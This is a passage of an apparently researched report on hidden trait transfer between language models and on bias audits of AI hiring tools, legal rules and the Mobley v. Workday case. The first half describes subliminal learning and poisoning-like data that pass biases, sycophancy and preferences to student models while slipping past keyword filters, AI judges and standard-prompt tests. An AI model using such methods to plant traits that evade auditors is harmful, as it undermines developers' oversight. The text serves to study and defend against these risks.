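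Cloud and colleagues also trained students on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, to check that the numbers alone did not change a model's favourite animal. Another control kept the teacher's numbers but shuffled them across its answers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that this sharply reduced the effect, so the effect depended on how the numbers were arranged as well as how often each appeared. The effect also largely disappeared when the teacher and student were built from different base models, the pretrained models that developers turn into finished ones.

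### Why the same starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this limit. Suppose that a teacher and a student start with identical weights, and that training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. Let J describe how strongly each weight affects the outputs on the student's training data. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes a small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

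δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the data are about. For example, suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and its output on a number task is 2u + v. Training the teacher to favour owls raises u by 0.1 and v by 0.3, which also raises that output by 0.5. If η is 0.1, the student's first step towards the teacher's output raises u by 0.1 and v by 0.05. Both weights have moved in the teacher's direction, so if they also affect answers about animals, the student's answers will change too.

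If the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, δ is the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so any step that overlaps with δ strengthens the trait a little in the student. The calculation fails if the two models start with different weights, because the gap between their outputs then reflects every difference between them.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, describes an experiment from the original study. A small teacher network learned to recognise handwritten digits. A student network with the same starting weights then learned, using only random noise as input, to match extra outputs of the teacher that had played no part in the teacher's training. The student then recognised digits with accuracy well above chance, although its training had not included any.

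The theorem shows that transfer is possible but, as Madl points out, not how much to expect. It also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because the teacher there got its preference from an instruction and still had the same weights as the student.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for this case. The researchers found that the instruction has much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's internal values. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's numbers without the instruction by adding a similar vector, which also changes its favourite animal. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was writing the numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference.

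The connection between an animal and particular numbers is probably an accident of a model's weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) tested this by adding random noise to the weights that the teacher and student shared. The noise should create more accidental connections, and transfer did become stronger. Another model would have different accidental connections, so the same numbers would have little effect on it.

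### Social bias on the BBQ benchmark

Favourite animals are a simplistic kind of trait, as Cloud and colleagues acknowledge, according to Nature Asia. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, tested social stereotypes instead, using BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. The correct answer to many BBQ questions is "unknown". For example, a text might mention that a man and a woman applied to lead a team, then ask who would be the better leader. The usual score for these questions is

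bias score = (2 × stereotyped answers / answers that name a group − 1) × (1 − accuracy) × 100

Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 70 of 100 questions, gives the stereotyped answer to 24 and the opposite answer to 6. Its score is (2 × 24/30 − 1) × 0.3 × 100 = 18, which is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of opposite ones. A model that always answers "unknown" scores 0, and one that always follows the stereotype scores 100.

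A model's score can rise without a stronger preference for stereotypes, because it answers "unknown" less often. If the same model answered "unknown" only 30 times, its score would rise to 42, even if it still chose the stereotype in four out of five of its other answers.

Cho and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and OLMo on model-written text that did not mention the stereotyped groups. Averaged over four stereotypes, the scores rose by up to 25.2 points for Llama, 19.5 for Mistral and 16.4 for OLMo. These are peak values during training, so they somewhat exaggerate the effect, but Llama's average increase was still about 22 points at two fixed stages. Reduced caution cannot fully explain the increases, because Llama's score for Muslims, the target of one stereotype, rose by 31.7 points at one stage while its scores for other religious groups fell by 3.0 on average.

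The teacher models in this study were deliberately biased, so the results do not show how often ordinary model-generated data pass on a stereotype. Training on mathematical text had no meaningful effect.

### How far traits cross between models

The main BBQ tests used a teacher from the same family as the student, and they show that the effect can occur within each of three families. When Mistral and OLMo learned from text written by a Llama teacher, the average change was +6.6 points for Mistral and −2.7 for OLMo, compared with +19.3 and +13.5 for text from their own families. These results mostly agree with the original study's finding that transfer needs a shared base model, though the increase for Mistral still needs explaining.

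Draganov and co-workers found that a bias could pass between model families such as Gemma and GPT through short answers to everyday requests, even after filters had removed every mention of its subject. They called this "phantom transfer". One likely reason for it is that ordinary text can carry faint traces of meaning, which any model can learn from. Jürß and Liò (2026) analysed such datasets in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*. For one that GPT-4.1 wrote with a bias towards the United Kingdom, the words closest to the dataset's overall slant included "telly" and "bloke".

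A model can also pass on a preference through its wording when the meaning stays almost fixed. Gisler and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and used another model to reject inaccurate paraphrases. Student models trained on paraphrases by a teacher model with a preference for dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was almost as large, 18.1 points, when every sentence insulted dolphins. The effect was much weaker for wolves and elephants, and not significant for owls. Teacher and student were the same model, so the experiment does not show that such preferences can pass between model families.

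Tang and colleagues tested which features shared by teacher and student matter for passing on a trait. They used small Pythia models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their pretraining text, or both. The teachers wrote only numbers. The table shows how many students were more likely to name the teacher's preferred animal than every student in a control group, and the typical increase in likelihood for those students.

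| What the teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but without them the effect was usually tiny. The medians overstate its size because they leave out the students that did not beat the controls. In a set of OLMo models, sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage over sharing only the pretraining text. Tang and colleagues also found that random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. The order of the numbers evidently matters more in some models than in others.

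Other replications gave conflicting results on whether the effect is robust. Nief and colleagues found it in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. They concluded that it was an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to training settings and the amount of data. With 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that preferred cats, a student named cats 3 percent of the time when training adjusted all its weights, and 87 percent of the time when training used the smallest add-on. With 500,000 lists, both kinds of student acquired a strong preference for cats.

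Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the most transfer in each case, so their figures show how much transfer can occur rather than how much a typical developer should expect. They still show that the effect can occur without LoRA.

### Defences outside the dataset

The most direct evidence supports choosing a teacher with a different base model from the student's. Feng and colleagues found that preferences could pass between different base models, but only weakly. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar result for the ability to count letters. A student with the same base model as its teacher improved greatly after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student with a different base model scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control, but reached 80.9 percent when trained directly on letter counting.

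This defence is weaker when the data carry traces of meaning. It may also fail when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models trained this way, though most of the models were small.

Developers can also test the student after training, which works however the trait was passed on, but they have to know what to ask and in what setting. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before each conversation) that identified the model as ChatGPT. The student named wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers with that prompt, 13.0 percent with no system prompt, and 0.9 percent with Qwen's usual prompt. A tester who used only the usual prompt would have missed the preference.

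Feng and colleagues found that direct questions can miss a trait too. Many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. Examining the student's weights may also help. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone.

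Data provenance is a record of where data came from. For generated text, the record should include the model that wrote the text, that model's base model, and the instructions it received. Gisler and colleagues recommend keeping such records and testing the teacher model for unwanted traits. Madl recommends provenance records for traits that other checks miss. In his experiments, a tendency to agree with users whether or not they were right passed to student models at about 63 percent of its strength in the teacher, and four kinds of audit failed to detect it.

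The case for keeping provenance records is mostly indirect, since neither study tested whether they prevent transfer. But developers need them to apply the other defences, because they must know which model was the teacher before they can test it or choose a different base model. Testing the teacher is not always enough. When Tang and colleagues rewrote one teacher's training documents in the first person, the teacher's preference for bears grew stronger, but less of it passed to the student. The records should therefore also cover the teacher's training data. Such records rarely exist for text collected from the web, and an AI detector cannot recover the teacher's missing instructions.

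### What an audit of the data can miss

Filtering by content is still worth doing because it removes open statements of a bias, but it cannot show that a dataset is safe. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied a keyword search and an AI judge to four datasets that appeared harmless, and neither flagged anything. After training on one of them, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader 98.4 percent of the time, up from 9.4 percent. Madl removed a company's name from everything a student model learned to predict, but the model's probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, because the model represents related words in similar ways.

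Statistical checks on a whole dataset detect bias better than reading examples one by one, because a slant too faint to notice in one answer can be detectable in the average of thousands. Jürß and Liò turned each answer into a vector, subtracted the average vector of answers that unbiased models gave to the same question, averaged the differences, and looked for the topics closest to the result. With an unbiased copy of the teacher for comparison, this method found a related topic for 97 percent of the biases, with a false alarm rate of 7 percent. Without one, it found a related topic for 57 percent, with a false alarm rate of 11 percent. The method identifies a topic but cannot distinguish praise from criticism, and the researchers tested it only on datasets made entirely by a biased teacher.

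Cho and colleagues' screen flagged 15 of 24 biased datasets and none of 12 neutral ones. With so few neutral datasets, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 22 percent. The screen flagged all six datasets with the religious stereotype but only one of six with the gender stereotype. An auditor also has to know which stereotype to look for.

Wang and colleagues tried to predict a student's behaviour by adding the average internal representation of the data to the untrained model. For Qwen3-14B, this method predicted the right direction of change for three of four topics, but it predicted that Reagan's share would rise to 22 percent, when it actually rose to 98.4 percent. They also picked the best result from a range of settings, which an auditor could not do without already knowing the answer.

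Even a perfect description of the data would leave the result uncertain, because the same lists of numbers made a model name cats 3 or 87 percent of the time depending on how Feng and colleagues trained it. An auditor can learn more by training a trial student with the base model and settings the developer plans to use, then testing its behaviour under several system prompts. The trial should use the full dataset, since a small sample may not pass on a trait that the whole dataset would.

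## Hiring tools: what audits and audit laws find

In 2014, Amazon began building software that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported on the project for Reuters, based on interviews with five people familiar with it. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from CVs the company had received over ten years. Most of those CVs came from men. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the system did not treat men and women alike when rating applicants for technical jobs. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs.

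Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms neutrally, but could not be sure that they would not discriminate in other ways. The software also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. It said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

Outsiders usually can't inspect a hiring tool's models and data, as Amazon could with its own, so they test how the tool behaves. These tests can also reveal a bias that a filter on the training data missed.

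### Identical CVs with different names

In a name-swap audit, the auditor makes copies of a CV that differ only in the applicant's name and compares the responses. If one group of names does better over many copies, the names must be the reason. Economists developed the method to test human recruiters. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, summarise two of the main experiments. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that CVs with names typical of white Americans received 50 percent more callbacks in Boston and Chicago than CVs with names typical of Black Americans. In a later experiment, researchers sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points in favour of white names.

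In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) applied the method to embedders, the models that retrieval systems use to find documents. They collected 554 CVs and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They gave each CV one of 120 first names and the surname Williams, which Black and white Americans are about equally likely to have. They selected the CVs whose vectors were closest to each job description's, as a recruiter's search software might, and tested whether each group was selected equally often.

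White names had a significant advantage in 85.1 percent of the tests, and female names in only 11.1 percent. These figures match 23 and 3 of the 27 combinations of three embedding models and nine occupations. They measure how often a group had an advantage, not how many applicants would have lost a place. Black men did worst, and in some comparisons the other group had the advantage in every test.

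For *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 invented CVs from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. PNAS Nexus published a later version in 2025. The researchers assigned qualifications and names at random, so the groups were equally qualified on average. The table compares each group with white men. The last column assumes that an employer hires everyone who scores at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants.

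| | Average score | Chance of being hired |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

GPT-3.5 usually gave scores in multiples of five, so an average loss of only 0.3 points on a 100-point scale could mean that 6 percent of Black men dropped a full step, for example from 80 to 75. The pattern remained when the prompt included a full job advertisement, with or without a statement about equal opportunities.

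### Why the two audits disagree about women

The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. Black men did worst in both. The studies do disagree about women as a whole, whom GPT-3.5 favoured and the embedding models did not.

One possible reason is that the models were trained differently. GPT-3.5 was trained with human feedback, which may have reduced output that appears prejudiced against women. The embedders were trained to place matching texts close together, which does little to remove an association between men and managers.

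Embedders may also be affected by how common a name is. In one of Wilson and Caliskan's sets, the white names were about 5.5 times as frequent as the Black men's names in Dolma, OLMo's pretraining text. This reflected the American population, but it also meant that a model had more exposure to the white names in training. Changing how the researchers matched name frequencies could reverse which race was favored in most tests. Shortening the CVs, which made the name a larger share of the text, increased the number of biased results by 22.2 percent.

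Models also split unfamiliar names into pieces. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) lists 18 Black names and 18 white names. The software split 16 of the Black names but only 8 of the white ones. An audit that compares these names cannot easily distinguish a reaction to race from a reaction to rare strings of letters, so the paper includes invented names such as "Zephyrox", which no group uses, as a comparison. Either reaction can lose a man called Jamal an interview, but knowing which one occurred helps a developer repair the model.

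### Tests of newer models

Gao and colleagues gave 14 models from 2023 to 2026 a simpler task. Each model read a real advertisement for an entry-level job and an invented candidate's profile, and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. There were 24,024 pairs of profiles with a Black and a white name. Only pairs with different answers affect the gap:

gap = (pairs with "yes" only for the white name − pairs with "yes" only for the Black name) / all pairs

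For GPT-3.5, this was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers used McNemar's test:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

If the names made no difference, this number would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20.

The next table shows the gaps for six of the models. A positive number means the model favoured white or male names, and a negative number means it favoured Black or female names.

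| Model | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

None of the 13 models released since 2024 significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, though two of those nine results were weak and, with so many tests, could be due to chance. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women.

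Gao and colleagues think that changes in post-training reversed the bias and later reduced it. This would fit the OLMo studies, in which post-training raised the share of women in the models' stories. However, GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023, so the claim about a whole generation rests on one example. The result also conflicts with An and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5 favoured women. The two studies used different lists of names and prompts, and the model was asked for a score in one and a yes or no in the other. An employer therefore can't assume that a published audit applies to its own prompt, even if it uses the same model.

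A small average gap can also hide many arbitrary decisions. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, but it gave the two names different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent of them. It favoured the Black name in about 2,200 of these pairs and the white name in about 1,500. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average, but an applicant could still lose an interview because of a name.

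### The comparison with human recruiters

Employers can reasonably point out that people discriminate too. In the large field experiment, the human race gap was 1.6 points, wider than that of most models in the audit by Gao and colleagues. Only GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B clearly exceeded it, and Llama's gap favored Black applicants. If the models with smaller gaps replaced recruiters who behaved like those in the experiment, Black applicants would probably get more interviews.

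The comparison is not exact, because a gap of 1.6 points is proportionally larger when a recruiter calls back 10 percent of applicants than when a model approves 80 percent, and because real recruiters saw complete applications. A more useful test would compare recruiters who use a tool with recruiters who don't, since people can also pick up a model's bias, as participants did in the experiments on judging faces.

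Software is much easier to test than people, and a developer can correct it once for every customer. But many employers may buy the same software, so an applicant it misjudges could be rejected by all of them for the same reason, whereas a prejudiced recruiter affects hiring at only one employer.

Names are also only one source of bias, so a tool that penalised the word "women's" but ignored first names would pass a name-swap audit. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) uses a wider range of cues. The male version of a sales assistant's CV belongs to "Mr. Daniel Hill (he/him)", a "strong, seasoned professional", and the female version has a different name, title, pronouns and opening adjective. This is closer to how real CVs differ, but it makes the cause of any bias harder to identify, because a model might respond to the adjective instead of gender.

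Hiding names does not remove the other cues, and may change scores in unexpected ways. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a fast version of Gemini scored an underqualified applicant's CV lower with a name than without one, whether the name was typical of Black, Hispanic or white people. A fast version of Claude scored a well-qualified applicant's CV higher with a man's or a woman's name than with none. An employer that removes names from only some applications could therefore create a new inequality.

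### CVs written by the model that reads them

Applicants also use language models to write their CVs, so a model may evaluate a CV it wrote. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested whether models prefer CVs they generated to equivalent ones written by people or by other models. The experiments showed that such a preference can distort the evaluation of candidates.

The comparison has to use equivalent CVs because a model might write better ones, and preferring a better CV is not a bias. One plausible cause of the remaining preference is that a model's own style is predictable to it, and preference tuning may have trained it to favour predictable text.

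This preference doesn't depend on race, sex or age, but it can still produce a gap between groups. Suppose that a screening model is twice as likely to select applicants who used it to write their CVs. If 60 percent of younger applicants and 20 percent of older ones did so, and all are equally qualified, the two groups' selection rates are in the ratio

(0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2) = 1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75

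Older applicants would be selected three-quarters as often, although nothing in their CVs showed their age. A name-swap audit would not detect this. An auditor could detect it by having several models and several people rewrite the same CVs, then checking whether the scores depend on which model or person rewrote them.

Generated text can also enter the hiring process when a recruiter reads a model's summary instead of the CV. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names from eight combinations of race and gender to examine how the name alone can change a summary's evaluative wording, and how that change affects later hiring decisions. An employer that tests only the final score would not see where such a difference began.

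### New York City's audit law

Few laws require anyone to audit hiring software for discrimination (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*). The best-known exception is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for a job in the city must have an independent auditor test it every year and publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). Fines for violations start at $500.

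The central measurement is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes as a group's selection rate relative to that of the most favoured group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. This is below 0.8, the "four-fifths" guideline that American regulators have long used as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.67, though the employer may be sued under another law.

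*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a count of only 19 audits in the law's first six months. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law, considered itself exempt or used no such tool.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular difficulty when employers did not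 disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants most need a regulator in these cases, since they may not know that software screened them.

The department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. A city law also orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees (New York City Council, *Local Laws of the City of New York for the Year 2026*, 2026).

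One difficulty for employers is that the rules vary from place to place. WLF (2026), a legal foundation, describes amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, that ban discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use it. A company that also hires in a place that requires an annual audit therefore has to run that audit as well as prevent discriminatory results in Illinois.

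### What an impact ratio can miss

An impact ratio can show that a tool selects women less often, but not why. The tool may be penalising the word "women's", relying on a requirement unrelated to the job, or reflecting a real difference in the applicants' qualifications. A name-swap audit can isolate the effect of a name, but it uses invented applications and does not measure who got interviews. An employer would learn more from using both the ratio and the audit.

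A good impact ratio does not prove that the tool is fair either. If the four groups were the same size, the gaps that An and colleagues found for GPT-3.5 would give Black men an impact ratio of about 0.91 relative to Black women, well above the four-fifths threshold. Yet for every million Black men screened at the 80-point cutoff, the model would reject 14,000 who would have passed if it had treated them like white men.

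Combining results from different jobs can also hide a problem. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 30 men and 20 women for the first, and 20 men and 30 women for the second. Each job has a ratio of 0.67, with women disadvantaged in the first and men in the second, but the combined ratio is 1.

For small groups, the ratio depends heavily on chance. If a tool selects 30 percent of the largest group and 2 of the 10 applicants in a small one, the small group's ratio is 0.67. One more selection would raise it to 1. Even if every applicant had the same 30 percent chance of selection, the tool would select two or fewer of the ten about 38 percent of the time. With 200 selected out of 1,000, the same ratio would be strong evidence of a difference. Auditors can combine several years of data for a small group, but the tool may have changed during those years.

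The required audit covers race and gender, so it would not detect the gap between younger and older applicants in the CV-writing example, or discrimination against disabled people. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by two auditors who built software for these audits, lists the range of groups covered and the reliability of the data among the law's main challenges.

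According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules call for historical data but sometimes allow an employer's published audit to use data from other employers. Those employers may have had different applicants or set up the same tool differently. The rules also let auditors decide how to access the tool and how to interpret the evidence.

### Europe's rules on training data

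Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act regulates the data used to develop "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment tools, rather than the systems' results. Developers will have to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, examine them for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce any they find. Under these rules, Amazon would have had to check ten years of mostly male CVs for such biases before anyone used the results of the models trained on them.

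These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley). It moved the start date for high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The wider legal basis could solve a problem for developers, because one that knows nothing about applicants' ethnicity or health cannot easily check whether its data misrepresent them.

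Examining the training data could reveal a problem before the tool rejects anyone, whereas an impact ratio can be calculated only afterwards. But the studies of OLMo showed that balanced data do not guarantee balanced results, and many hiring products rely on language models whose makers have never published their pretraining data. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) examines this problem in hiring, where one company may supply the model, another the product and a third the applicants. Each company can see only part of the system, which makes it harder to find a fault and to decide who should fix it.

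### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit is testing whether the supplier of hiring software can be held responsible for discrimination. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and every employer rejected him, sometimes within hours. According to BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which could reproduce past bias much as Amazon's models did. Workday denies this.

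Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools look only at applicants' qualifications and are "not trained to use—or even identify" characteristics such as race, age or disability. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost did not use race either. Mobley's CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs say this could have indicated his race. The judge has also allowed a claim that the software can reject people because of "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

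The case is about disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that private lawsuits of this kind have become more important because an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley earlier in the case.

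In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to bring the other claims on behalf of whole classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the objections Workday filed on 10 November. Workday argues that it is a vendor and made none of the hiring decisions. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each decides whether to switch on the three disputed features. Two companies built those features and trained them on different data. Workday also says there is no evidence that the features scored most of the people who joined the age claim.

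These objections are serious, because a feature cannot have caused a rejection at an employer that never switched it on, and a tool may treat groups alike in one configuration but not in another. Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected with or without software. It would be better to compare each group's selection rates at the two sets of employers. The plaintiffs' expert could not do this for age, because the data Workday handed over did not include applicants' ages.

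No court has decided whether the tools discriminate. The judge will hear arguments on 9 March 2027 about whether the applicants can sue as groups. Workday has tested its software for bias, but in June 2026 the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the results, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Confidentiality may encourage companies to look for faults they would otherwise rather not know about. But it also keeps applicants from seeing the evidence, which makes it harder to trust that a system's faults can be found.
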